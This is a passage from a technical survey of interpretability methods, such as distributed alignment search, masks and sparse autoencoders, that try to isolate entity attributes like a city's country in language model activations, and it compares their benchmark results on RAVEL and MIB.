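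With a base input of (false, true) and a source input of (true, true), replacing just the first input should make the network output "true". Swapping the first neuron gives an output of −0.26, which counts as "false". Rotating the vector back by 20°, swapping its first coordinate and undoing the rotation gives 0.08, which counts as "true".

In this example, too, the angle was known. DAS finds the directions by gradient descent:

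1. Start with $k$ random directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, as the rows of a matrix $W$.
2. Take a base prompt that asks for the attribute and a source prompt about another entity, and replace the base vector with $\hat{h} = (I - W^\top W)\, h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\, h_{\text{source}}$.
3. Run the remaining layers and compute the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F, x, x'),\; A_{E'}\big)$, where $F$ is the feature spanned by $W$.
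4. Trace the loss back through those layers and adjust $W$ to reduce it, keeping its rows at right angles. The language model's own weights do not change.

With $k = 1$ and $W = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, step 2 is the edit that worked in the opening example. For larger $k$, rotating the rows of $W$ among themselves leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, so many different sets of rows define the same edit. DAS therefore finds a subspace, and the individual rows have no meaning of their own.

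The original version of DAS learned a full rotation matrix, which has 16.8 million entries for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Huang and colleagues learn only the $k$ directions they swap, which is about 524,000 numbers when $k = 128$. On their hardware, training on 1,000 swaps took about 50 seconds with DAS at $k = 128$ and 35 seconds with DBM.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that the network first determines whether each pair matches. When they made swaps along directions learned by DAS, the network gave the answer this hypothesis predicts in up to 100% of cases, compared with 60% when they swapped the best groups of neurons they found by exhaustive search.

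They also tried DAS on networks with random weights. DAS could not make small networks behave as the hypothesis predicts, but it had some success when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Apparently, DAS can exploit accidental structure if it has enough dimensions to search.

### How large should the subspace be?

Ordinary DAS does not learn the size $k$ by gradient descent, so finding the best size for a vector of 1,024 numbers would in principle require training DAS 1,024 times. Huang and colleagues again tried only 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, and the larger sizes scored better for most attributes.

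Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size part of training. Their Boundless DAS learns a full rotation together with a boundary $b$, and it swaps the rotated coordinates that come before the boundary. For a single attribute, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - i}{\beta}\right),$$

leaving out a factor that marks the lower end of the range. The temperature $\beta$ falls during training, as in DBM, until each coordinate is on one side or the other. A single boundary is enough because the rotation can put the useful directions first.

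Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They asked the model whether a price lay between two limits, which it answered correctly 85% of the time. The method found subspaces that acted as two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. Swapping the values of these variables between prompts gave the predicted answer at least as often as the model solved the original task.

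### Training for isolation as well

A subspace that is too large can change the target attribute by changing everything. In the two-neuron example, DAS with $k = 2$ swaps the entire vector. This changes the country as intended, which minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}$. It also changes the language, but that does not affect the loss.

Huang and colleagues therefore add base prompts about the other attributes, for which the desired answer is the one the base entity already has. If $A$ is the target attribute and $x_B$ is a base prompt about another attribute $B$, multi-task DAS (MDAS) minimises

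$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDAS}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F, x_A, x'),\; A_{E'}\big) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F, x_B, x'),\; B_E\big).$$

A direction that changes the language now adds to the loss. If $k$ is larger than necessary, the extra directions can do little harm as long as later layers do not respond to them. Grant and colleagues include a subspace of such directions in their account of DAS, for activity that does not affect the model's behaviour. The two-neuron example has no such subspace, so $k$ has to be 1.

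The same change turns DBM into multi-task DBM (MDBM). Huang and colleagues found that MDBM generally worked better without the L1 penalty, because the isolation loss already discourages it from swapping unnecessary neurons.

The MDAS loss gives the target attribute the same weight as all the other attributes together, as the disentanglement score does, so MDAS trains on a smooth version of the quantity that RAVEL measures. Testing on new entities or prompts checks whether the result generalises, but MDAS still has an advantage over methods trained for another purpose. RLAP trains for erasure, and a sparse autoencoder trains to reconstruct vectors with few active latents. These different training objectives may account for part of any difference in the methods' scores.

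### Choosing the token and the subspace from a description

With MDAS, a researcher chooses which token's vector to edit and trains a separate subspace for each attribute. *HyperDAS* automates both steps with a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures another computation, here the swap. The researcher gives the hypernetwork a base prompt, a source prompt, and a description such as "the country of a city".

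1. A transformer with eight blocks processes the description. Its attention also has access to the vectors that the language model computes on the two prompts. The result is a single vector $e$ that represents the attribute.
2. The system scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also scores the option of leaving each base token alone. For "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it should pair "nna" with "Paris".
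3. A small network turns $e$ into a vector $v$, which determines how to reflect a stored set of directions $R'$:

$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2\, v v^\top}{v^\top v}\right).$$

4. The system swaps the components along the rows of $R$ at the tokens it selected.

Step 3 applies a mirror reflection called a Householder transformation. A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new directions are still at right angles to each other. In the two-neuron example, a reflection can turn the axis of neuron 1 into the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

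However, a single reflection changes a large subspace only slightly. It affects only the component along $v$, so a subspace of 128 dimensions, the size used for the main results, keeps at least 127 of them. The subspaces for country and language therefore share at least 126 dimensions. Any difference between the two edits must come from the remaining one or two dimensions of each subspace, or from the choice of tokens.

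The hypernetwork trains on the model's answers, both for prompts where the edit should change the answer and for prompts where it should not. During training, the edited vector can blend vectors from several source tokens. In the final test, each source token can go to only one base token, and vice versa. To prepare the system for this, an additional loss penalises sending one source token to several base tokens. Without that loss, the system tended to copy the last token of the source entity into most of the base prompt, which stopped working under the one-to-one rule. When the loss was too strong, the system blended all the vectors, scoring nearly perfectly when blending was allowed but failing completely in the final test.

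The researchers hide the end of the base prompt from the hypernetwork, starting at the mention of the attribute, to block a shortcut. Suppose the description specifies a city's latitude and the base prompt ends with "is a city in the country of". A hypernetwork with access to those last words could learn to make no edit whenever the prompt and the description concern different attributes. It would then preserve every other attribute without finding a subspace for latitude.

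Surprisingly, for cities with three-token names, the main version of the method usually copies information from the last token of the source name into the second-to-last token of the base name. A variant that must treat both prompts alike uses the last token in both.

HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS to train for one epoch on the country attribute of cities, but its memory use doesn't grow as attributes are added. For all 23 attributes in RAVEL, HyperDAS and the language model together take 68 GB, compared with about 110 GB for 23 separate MDAS features.

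### Selecting latents with a classifier or a mask

An autoencoder's score depends on how researchers select its latents as well as on the latents themselves. The binary masks that replaced the classifier in later tests work as in DBM, but they swap latents instead of neurons:

$$f = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \odot f_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T) \odot f_{\text{source}}.$$

Chaudhary and Geiger trained such masks over 20 passes through the training data, lowering $T$ from 10 to 0.1 and keeping the autoencoder's weights fixed.

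For example, suppose one latent is active for all European cities and another only for French ones. Both help to predict that a city is in Europe, so the classifier for continent may select both. Swapping the French latent can also change the country, which lowers Isolation. Training a mask for isolation penalizes such changes, so it can exclude the French latent.

The classifier can also select too few latents. If two latents carry nearly the same information about Europe, one may be enough to predict the continent, and the L1 penalty discourages using both. After the swap, the omitted latent keeps its European value, so the model may still answer "Europe". Mask training would reveal this, because the model would give the wrong answer until the feature included both latents. Selecting a latent that predicts the continent but has no effect on the output also wouldn't reduce the loss in mask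 training.

The mask thus adds supervision to an unsupervised autoencoder through thousands of choices about which latents to swap. It cannot change the latents, so if a single latent carries both country and continent, no mask can separate the two. A good score with a mask means that the autoencoder contains latents that separate the attributes, but someone without labelled examples might not have been able to find them.

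Such a mask may also overfit to the entities in its training data. Chaudhary and Geiger had only 40 cities and used the same ones in their training and test swaps. They reused the cities to give the autoencoders the best chance of success, but this means they didn't test whether the selected latents would work for other cities.

Comparing an autoencoder's latents with neurons is fairer if both are selected by the same procedure. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, DBM selects neurons by training on interventions, while a classifier selects the autoencoder's latents, so a difference in score could come from either the coordinates or the selection procedure. Chaudhary and Geiger train the same kind of mask to select neurons, latents and directions learned by DAS, although DAS also uses the answers to learn its directions.

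The table lists the training signals for the coordinates and for the selection separately. "Target answers" are the model's answers about the attribute the edit should change, and "all answers" also include its answers about attributes the edit should preserve. Researchers also choose the layer. For the main RAVEL results, Huang and colleagues used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types.

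| Method | Supervision for the coordinates | Supervision for the selection | Invertible? | What researchers tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA with classifier | none | attribute labels | yes | L1 penalty, weight threshold |
| SAE with classifier | none | attribute labels | only with perfect reconstruction | number of latents, sparsity, L1 penalty, weight threshold |
| SAE with mask | none | all answers | only with perfect reconstruction | number of latents, sparsity, mask temperature |
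| RLAP | attribute labels | same step | yes | number of directions $k$ |
| DBM | none (neurons) | target answers | yes | temperature, L1 penalty |
| MDBM | none (neurons) | all answers | yes | temperature, usually no L1 penalty |
| DAS | target answers | same step | yes | number of directions $k$ |
| MDAS | all answers | same step | yes | number of directions $k$ |
| HyperDAS | all answers, plus a description | same step, including tokens | yes | number of directions $k$, strength of the token-pairing loss |

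## Which methods separate attributes best?

Methods that learn directions from swaps have come first in each of the main comparisons on RAVEL's data. In 2024, MDAS had the highest score on Llama2-7B. HyperDAS then beat it on Llama3-8B, and DAS led the other baselines on both models in MIB's city test. The scores are modest, though. On entities outside its training data, MDAS made Llama2-7B give the source entity's value in only about a third of swaps.

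### The 2024 results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues tested seven methods and the whole-vector swap. According to their appendix, they used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the rest, chose feature sizes on the development set, and ran the final test once, so small differences between methods mean little. But in the main text they write that they evaluated every layer and reported the highest test score, which would make all the scores slightly too high.

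The Isolation and Cause columns below are averages of their published results for the five entity types.

| Method | Isolation, new entities | Cause, new entities | Score, new entities | Score, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector swap | – | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 25.8 | 53.1 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 67.9 | 29.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | 59.4 | 38.3 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 61.0 | 43.3 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
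| MDBM | 60.7 | 46.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 65.2 | 47.7 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 87.8 | 32.5 | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA does about as well as swapping the entire vector. It has the highest Cause score in the table and by far the lowest Isolation score, so its features evidently contain most of the model's information about the entity. The sparse autoencoder and RLAP score about the same as an edit that does nothing, which would get roughly 48. They do change answers, but their losses in Isolation offset their gains in Cause.

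The four methods that train on the model's answers after a swap score highest on new entities. Among them, DAS and MDAS, which learn directions, beat DBM and MDBM, which choose neurons, by 4.3 and 6.4 points respectively.

MDAS leads DAS only because of its higher Isolation score. Its Cause score is 15 points lower, so DAS is better for a researcher who mainly wants the answer to change. For the masks, multi-task training instead raised Cause by 3.4 points from DBM to MDBM and left Isolation at about 61. This may be because MDBM usually had no penalty on large masks. For an object's size, DBM swapped so little that its Cause score was 2.0. MDBM raised that score to 27.5, but Isolation fell from 98.0 to 74.5.

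### Cities, verbs and laureates

MDAS's advantage over DAS depends heavily on the type of entity. These are the scores on new entities:

| Entity type | DAS Isolation | DAS Cause | MDAS Isolation | MDAS Cause | MDAS's lead in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 51.3 | 73.0 | 89.8 | 57.1 | 11.3 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.3 | 36.6 | 87.6 | 34.0 | 5.3 |
| Verb | 51.3 | 52.3 | 90.2 | 8.8 | −2.3 |
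| Physical object | 84.0 | 38.1 | 88.0 | 33.9 | −0.2 |
| Occupation | 64.9 | 38.7 | 83.4 | 28.5 | 4.2 |

For cities, MDAS scores 16 points lower than DAS on Cause but 38 points higher on Isolation. The difference is clearest for the country feature. With DAS, swapping this feature changes the country in 83.8% of cases but preserves the other attributes in only 30.1%. Most people would consider the MDAS edit better, since it changes the country in 65.6% of cases and preserves the other attributes in 82.7%.

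Cities alone account for about 60% of MDAS's overall lead. Later benchmarks kept only cities, or cities and laureates, so they test multi-task training on the material where it helped most.

On verbs, MDAS has an Isolation score of 90.2 but a Cause score of only 8.8, which means its edits do almost nothing. For the past tense, it changes the answer as intended in 1.2% of swaps, so training for isolation didn't find a feature for that attribute. The disentanglement score is nearly the same for MDAS as for DAS, even though the DAS edit changed almost everything.

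For laureates, MDAS has an average Cause score of 34.0, but its results vary widely by attribute. It changes gender in 78.0% of swaps, field in 58.0%, country of birth in 28.0%, award year in 4.0% and birth year in 2.0%. No method got above 2.3% for birth year, including PCA, whose swap was broad enough to lower Isolation to 30.8. The last token of the name at layer 7 probably doesn't hold the birth year in a form that a swap can transfer, since an edit as broad as PCA's is unlikely to have failed because the feature was too small.

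### Buying Cause with Isolation

Larger features tend to raise Cause and lower Isolation because each added direction may carry more information about the source's continent, but also about its language and time zone. Eventually, the continent answer has changed in nearly every case where it will, and adding more directions only damages the other attributes.

On cities, DBM, MDBM and MDAS have similar Cause scores (61.0, 59.9 and 57.1), so they change the target attribute about equally often. Their Isolation scores are 52.6, 63.8 and 89.8, so MDAS changes the city's other attributes much less. MDAS also beats PCA, RLAP and the sparse autoencoder on both measures. Huang and colleagues report that it can reach high scores with a feature that has only about 4% as many dimensions as the vector.

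The layer matters as well as the size. The researchers tested MDAS's country feature at different layers and found that features from early layers did not work on new cities. Cause became fairly high at layer 8, and Isolation rose from about 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16, where the disentanglement score peaked. They report results by layer only for a city's country. They tested the other four entity types at layer 7, just before the country feature started to work, so some of the low Cause scores for those types could be due to the choice of layer.

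### Why new entities are harder than new prompts

MDAS scores 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new prompts about familiar entities. The second score is higher because Cause rises from 32.5 to 48.2, even though Isolation drops from 87.8 to 83.0.

One reason is that a new prompt does not always give the method a new vector. If a prompt opens with "Paris", the vector at "Paris" is the same whatever question follows, so MDAS may already have trained on it. A new city always has a vector that MDAS has not trained on.

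A method can also do well on new prompts by learning something specific to each entity. This is fairly easy when the vectors have more dimensions than there are entities, as they do here. The largest gains on new prompts are where we'd expect if methods were doing this. MDAS's Cause score rises from 33.9 to 61.4 for physical objects and from 8.8 to 26.8 for verbs, each of which has its own past tense.

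Cities are an exception to this pattern, as all seven methods do slightly worse on new prompts about cities than on new cities. Many cities share a continent, country or language, so the training cities cover most of the test cities' values, which makes generalising to a new city comparatively easy. Cities share a latitude or longitude less often, and for these attributes MDAS does better on familiar cities than on new ones. Its Cause score rises from 47.6 to 57.0 for latitude and from 46.0 to 62.0 for longitude.

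The drop comes largely from the language attribute, where MDAS's Cause score falls from 51.7 to 20.0 on new prompts. Every other method's language score also falls. If the 90 city templates are spread evenly over the six attributes, each has about 15, with only about four in the test set. One or two awkward templates could then account for much of the fall.

### HyperDAS against MDAS

*HyperDAS* reports an average of 84.7 on Llama3-8B, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. The researchers trained a separate HyperDAS for each entity type and used the best layer between 10 and 15 for both methods. The table gives Isolation first and Cause second. The last column shows the HyperDAS variant that must treat the base and source prompts alike when choosing tokens.

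| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, prompts treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 77.9 / 55.8 | 93.9 / 70.8 | 90.9 / 76.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 93.5 / 56.0 | 95.1 / 55.4 | 88.4 / 59.2 |
| Verb | 79.6 / 74.3 | 98.9 / 93.0 | 82.9 / 42.3 |
| Physical object | 97.9 / 85.0 | 97.2 / 92.7 | 97.5 / 94.8 |
| Occupation | 88.1 / 50.7 | 99.1 / 50.4 | 89.1 / 47.1 |
| Average score | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

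Most of the lead comes from cities and verbs. For laureates the two methods are practically level.

The comparison can't establish that HyperDAS finds better directions than MDAS, because the methods also differ in where they can edit. HyperDAS edits more than one token in 53% of cases, so it can change information that MDAS, which edits only the last token of the name, can't. HyperDAS can also read from one position and write to another. Without that ability, its average falls to 76.9, less than a point above MDAS, mainly because its verb scores drop sharply. On cities, the restricted variant scores slightly higher than the main one.

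Choosing tokens is not enough by itself, however. When the researchers removed the subspace and had the system swap whole vectors on cities, it scored 97.4 on Isolation but only 0.8 on Cause, because it had learned to almost never change the model's answers.

A single HyperDAS trained on all five entity types averaged about 81, still ahead of the separately trained MDAS features. It did better on occupations than the version trained only on occupations. The variant that treats both prompts alike did poorly when trained on all five types together, averaging 54.8, with Cause scores between 2 and 22.

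None of these scores are directly comparable with the 60.1 that MDAS scored on Llama2-7B. The test prompts here are new, but the test entities also appear in the training data, so the closest comparison is MDAS's earlier score of 65.6 on new prompts. The verb data also has only two attributes, past tense and third-person singular, so an edit has to preserve one other attribute instead of three. On Llama2-7B with new prompts, MDAS had Cause scores of 17.3 and 24.3 for these attributes, whereas here it reaches 74.3 for verbs. Some combination of the easier isolation requirement, the newer model and the deeper layers must explain the increase, but nobody has separated their effects.

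### The baselines in MIB

Mueller and colleagues tested a similar set of methods on more kinds of problem. In the causal variable track of their benchmark, a method must find where a model represents one intermediate value in a computation. These values include the city attributes from RAVEL, the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the carried 1 in a two-digit addition, and the position of a repeated name in a sentence about two people. They used Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, but did not test every model on every problem.

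For the city attributes, the researchers train DAS and the masks both on prompts whose answers should change and on prompts whose answers should stay the same, so these methods are closer to MDAS and MDBM than to the single-task methods in the 2024 comparison. The same kind of mask selects neurons, principal components or autoencoder latents, and the autoencoders come from the public GemmaScope and LlamaScope collections. At each layer, the researchers try the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and keep the better result.

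Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, later scored random directions on the same test for comparison, swapping a random subspace with as many dimensions as the one DAS used. Each cell gives the average accuracy over layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
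| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask on neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask on PCA | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Mask on SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole-vector swap | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Random directions | 61 (62) | 50 (51) | 55 (55) | 62 (62) | 51 (51) | 56 (57) |

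The random row probably shows the score of an edit that changes almost no answers. Such an edit would get 50% because half of the base prompts are about attributes that should stay the same. The rest of its score would come from pairs of cities that already share the target value. If about a quarter of the pairs were on the same continent, the edit would score about 62% for continent, as random directions do.

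Averaged over layers, the autoencoder's latents score within 3 points of random directions in all six columns, and below them in four. Neurons do only a little better. At the best layer, the latents score 0 to 10 points above random directions, neurons 3 to 18, and DAS 13 to 23. For the continent, an accuracy of 72% is only 10 points above the 62% that a random edit gets.

DAS is the only method with a clear lead in every column, both on average and at the best layer. Neurons beat SAE latents in all six averages, although at the best layer the latents are a point ahead in two columns. Mueller and colleagues write that, apart from the whole-vector swap, masks on SAE latents are the worst method in every case. That isn't true of the city results, where principal components have a lower average than the latents in every column.

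The wider set of tasks mostly supports DAS too. It has the best average for every quantity in the multiple-choice tasks. In the addition task, its average is highest on Llama-3.1, at 54%, but Gemma-2 stays close to chance with every method. However, Muratore and Mathis could not reproduce the published DAS error for one quantity in the task with the two names. They got 2.93, while the benchmark lists 2.08. An error of 2.93 would make DAS worse than the masks on that quantity instead of better.

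### Facts that do not lie along straight directions

All the methods so far swap neurons, latents or straight directions, and a model might store an attribute in a way that none of these can separate. Suppose the two-neuron model held $c$ in neuron 1 and $l + c^2$ in neuron 2. A base city with $c = 1$ and $l = 1$ then has the vector $(1, 2)$, and a source city with $c = 3$ and $l = -1$ has $(3, 8)$. Changing only the base city's country to 3 should produce $(3, 10)$, a move of $(2, 8)$. But the two cities' vectors differ by only $(2, 6)$, and a swap along a straight direction can't move a vector farther than the distance between them, so no rotation can produce this edit. A featurizer that first subtracts the square of neuron 1 from neuron 2 recovers $c$ and $l$ exactly, and $c$ can then be swapped without changing $l$.

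*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that scored new methods on MIB's hidden test data. One team entered two methods in the causal variable track and improved on the baselines by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. The city attributes are one of the track's five tasks, so this overall result doesn't show that a non-linear featurizer would separate a city's continent from its language better than DAS does. Mueller and colleagues had suggested non-linear features for a different problem, the carried digit in addition, where their baselines did poorly.

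However, a more flexible featurizer can fit more patterns, including ones that have little to do with how the model works. Muratore and Mathis restricted their method to linear maps for this reason.

### Training on the model's own answers

DAS needs the right answer for each swap in its training data. Muratore and Mathis's method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), takes the target from the model instead. The researcher writes a list of possible answers $o_1, \dots, o_k$ and a rule for what a swap should do. PSI then measures how the unedited model divides its probability among the listed answers:

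$$q_i(x) = \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(o_j \mid x)}.$$

For the city attributes, the rule is

$$\tau = \gamma\, q(\text{source}) + (1 - \gamma)\, q(\text{base}),$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the attribute that the edit should change and 0 otherwise. If the model gives "Asia" 70% of the listed probability for Tokyo, then an edit to the continent of Paris should give "Asia" 70% as well. A language question about Paris should keep the probabilities it had before. PSI swaps a subspace in the same way as DAS, and trains the subspace to bring the edited model's probabilities close to $\tau$.

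PSI scores lower than DAS on the city test for all three attributes on both models. Averaged over layers, it scores 68 for continent, 54 for country and 59 for language on Gemma-2, and 64, 54 and 60 on Llama-3.1. These averages are higher than those of the other published baselines, except for continent on Llama-3.1, where the neuron mask averages 68.

The leads alone would not convince me of that second result, because four of the five are only one or two points and each number comes from a single training run.

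At the best layer, PSI scores lower than the neuron mask in two columns: country on Gemma-2 (60 against 65) and continent on Llama-3.1 (77 against 80).

PSI's weakness seems to come from its training targets. The answer list for the city test contains the values of all three attributes, and the model often spreads its probability widely over them. On continent prompts, the listed answer with the highest probability is the correct continent only 43.8% of the time, so PSI often trains towards a target that is wrong or spread over several answers, while DAS trains towards the correct one. In multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, where the list contains only the four option labels, PSI and DAS perform about equally well when given the same amount of training. Training on correct answers therefore seems to help most when the model's own probabilities are a poor guide to what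 it knows.

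## Do sparse autoencoders separate facts better than neurons do?

MIB found that SAE latents do no better than neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger had come to much the same conclusion in 2024, with a smaller model and only two attributes. Their experiment is simple enough to show two ways an autoencoder can fail. The autoencoder can damage the vector when rebuilding it, and its latents can mix the facts they are supposed to separate.

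### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is not good at geography, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five solved examples before each question, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". They kept only cities whose country and continent the model then got right. To give the autoencoders the best chance, they also dropped cities whose names take more than one token. This left 40 cities, from which they made 1,600 swaps to change the country and 1,600 to change the continent. They used 70% of the swaps for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

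They tested four publicly available autoencoders. One, by the researcher Joseph Bloom, has the standard design, with the loss given earlier. OpenAI's is a top-k autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ most active latents and sets the others to zero. The other two, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use end-to-end training, which also penalises changes in the language model's output when the rebuilt vector replaces the original. The second Apollo autoencoder also penalises changes in the vectors at later layers.

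The baseline is neurons selected with the same kind of mask as the latents, and DAS is the ceiling. The table shows layer 1 results for edits that should change the country and preserve the continent. The last column gives the share of questions the model still answers correctly when it runs on the rebuilt vector without any swap. All figures are percentages.

| Coordinates | Country changed | Continent preserved | Score | Knowledge after rebuilding |
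|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE, with later-layer penalty | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |

Only the OpenAI autoencoder performs about as well as the neurons. Its two-point lead amounts to about six of the 320 test swaps, and at layer 5 it scores 70 to the neurons' 73. At that layer, Bloom's autoencoder scores 64 and Apollo's two autoencoders each score 44. DAS stays at about 95 for the first seven layers and then gets worse, because the model moves its information about the city to other tokens.

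### Why neurons score 71

The neuron score overstates how well neurons separate country from continent. When the aim is to change the country, the mask swaps 89% of the neurons and the edit preserves the continent in only 46% of cases, so it comes close to replacing Paris with Tokyo altogether. When the aim is to change the continent, the mask swaps only 12% of the neurons. The country then stays the same in 97% of cases, but the continent changes as intended in only 48%.

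These two edits are nearly opposites, yet both get the country right almost every time and the continent right about half the time. A likely explanation is that nearly half of the city pairs share a continent. Forty cities make exactly 1,600 ordered pairs if we include each city paired with itself, so Chaudhary and Geiger apparently did not leave such pairs out. Let $p$ be the percentage of pairs on the same continent. An edit that swaps the entire vector always changes the country, and it gets the continent right whenever the two cities share one. Its score is

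$$\frac{100 + p}{2}.$$

An edit that does nothing gets the same score when the aim is to change the continent, because it always preserves the country, and the continent is already right for $p$ percent of the pairs. If $p$ is about 47, both edits score about 73 without separating country from continent. The neuron masks score between 71 and 73 for both kinds of edit at both layers.

The value of $p$ is inferred from these scores, not taken from the paper, but it would also explain why the mask swaps nearly everything in one case and nearly nothing in the other. Two cities share a continent more often than they share a country, so a mask that can't separate the two facts scores best by getting the country right, whatever happens to the continent.

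A method can swap most of its coordinates and still preserve other facts. DAS swaps 76% of its rotated coordinates to change the country, but it preserves the continent in 93% of cases because the continent lies in the 24% it does not swap.

### How much of the failure is reconstruction damage?

Chaudhary and Geiger insert the vector that the autoencoder rebuilds, so errors in that vector can lower the autoencoder's score even before they swap any latents. With Bloom's autoencoder at layer 1, the model can answer only 56% of the questions it answered before, so even perfectly separated latents could hardly score well.

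We can estimate how much of each score this damage explains, though these estimates are not published results. Suppose a mask swaps every latent, so the model runs on a rebuilt version of the source city's vector. If rebuilding damages source and base cities equally, the score should be about 73% of the knowledge that survives.

| Autoencoder and layer | Knowledge after rebuilding | Expected score if every latent is swapped | Actual score |
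|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, layer 1 | 95 | 70 | 73 |
| Bloom, layer 1 | 56 | 41 | 43 |
| Apollo end-to-end, layer 1 | 67 | 49 | 54 |
| OpenAI, layer 5 | 88 | 65 | 70 |
| Bloom, layer 5 | 77 | 57 | 64 |

The actual scores are only two to seven points above the estimates. Reconstruction damage therefore seems to explain most of the differences between these autoencoders, but not why they all score so far below DAS. The OpenAI autoencoder preserves 95% of the model's knowledge at layer 1 but scores 21 points below DAS. Most of that gap must come from latents that mix country with continent, or from a mask that didn't select the right latents.

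The Apollo autoencoders don't fit this pattern. At layer 5 they preserve 83% to 84% of the model's knowledge but score only 44, although swapping every latent should score about 60. Their masks may have trained badly. At layer 1, the version with the later-layer penalty supposedly preserves only 1% of the model's knowledge, yet the edited model gives the intended country 86% of the time. Chaudhary and Geiger do not explain this, and it is hard to see how both numbers can be right if the two tests used the same rebuilt vectors.

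Reconstruction error is a poor predictor of how much knowledge an autoencoder preserves. At layer 5, the average squared error is about 2,400 for the Apollo autoencoders and 644 for OpenAI's, but the Apollo autoencoders preserve nearly as much knowledge on the country data. Chaudhary and Geiger take this as weak evidence that end-to-end training helps to preserve what the model needs. Bloom's autoencoder has its largest error by far at the last layer, about 847,000, but the model still answers every question correctly there because no later layer uses the city's vector.

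### What restoring the error can repair

The obvious remedy is to add the reconstruction error back after the swap, so that the edited vector becomes

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{base}} + W_D\big(m \odot (f_{\text{source}} - f_{\text{base}})\big).$$

If the mask selects no latents, the second term is zero and the model runs on its original vector. This should help most on questions whose answers are supposed to stay the same.

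It does nothing for latents that carry both a city's country and its continent, however accurate the rest of the vector is.

Restoring the error can even make the target attribute harder to change, because the error comes from the base city's vector and may contain some of the information that the edit is meant to replace. Suppose an autoencoder captures 60% of the part of the vector that encodes the country. Without the error, swapping Paris's latents for Tokyo's gives the model 60% of "Japan" and nothing of "France". With the error restored, the vector also contains the other 40% of "France", which competes with "Japan". This could be why Karvonen and colleagues found that restoring the error lowered the Cause score as well as the average.

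Mueller and colleagues restore what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and in their tests the latents still do no better than neurons. Reconstruction damage therefore does not fully explain the poor results.

### Comparing autoencoders with supervised dictionaries

Country and continent are categories that people chose, and a language model may organise its knowledge differently. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) raises this concern about the tests on city facts. It uses indirect object identification, a task for which other researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The earlier work found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that occurs once,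 the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first.

For each attribute value, Makelov and colleagues computed a vector directly from labelled prompts. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. Together these vectors form a supervised feature dictionary. It approximates the activation for any prompt $p$ by adding one vector per attribute to the overall average $\bar{a}$:

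$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{single name}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}}.$$

They change the single name from Mary to Alex by subtracting Mary's vector and adding Alex's. Like an autoencoder's dictionary, these vectors describe an activation as a sum of a few fixed directions. The vectors are an easier standard to meet than DAS, because they are not trained on the results of edits.

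Their first test measures how well the dictionary approximates the activations of the relevant attention heads. The researchers replace those activations with the dictionary's version and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right name. Then they remove the dictionary's version and leave only the average activation and the reconstruction error. If the model can still do the task, the error must contain information that the dictionary missed, which is why restoring the error in an edit is a problem. Standard autoencoders did well on both measurements when trained on sentences from this task, but not when trained on general web text.

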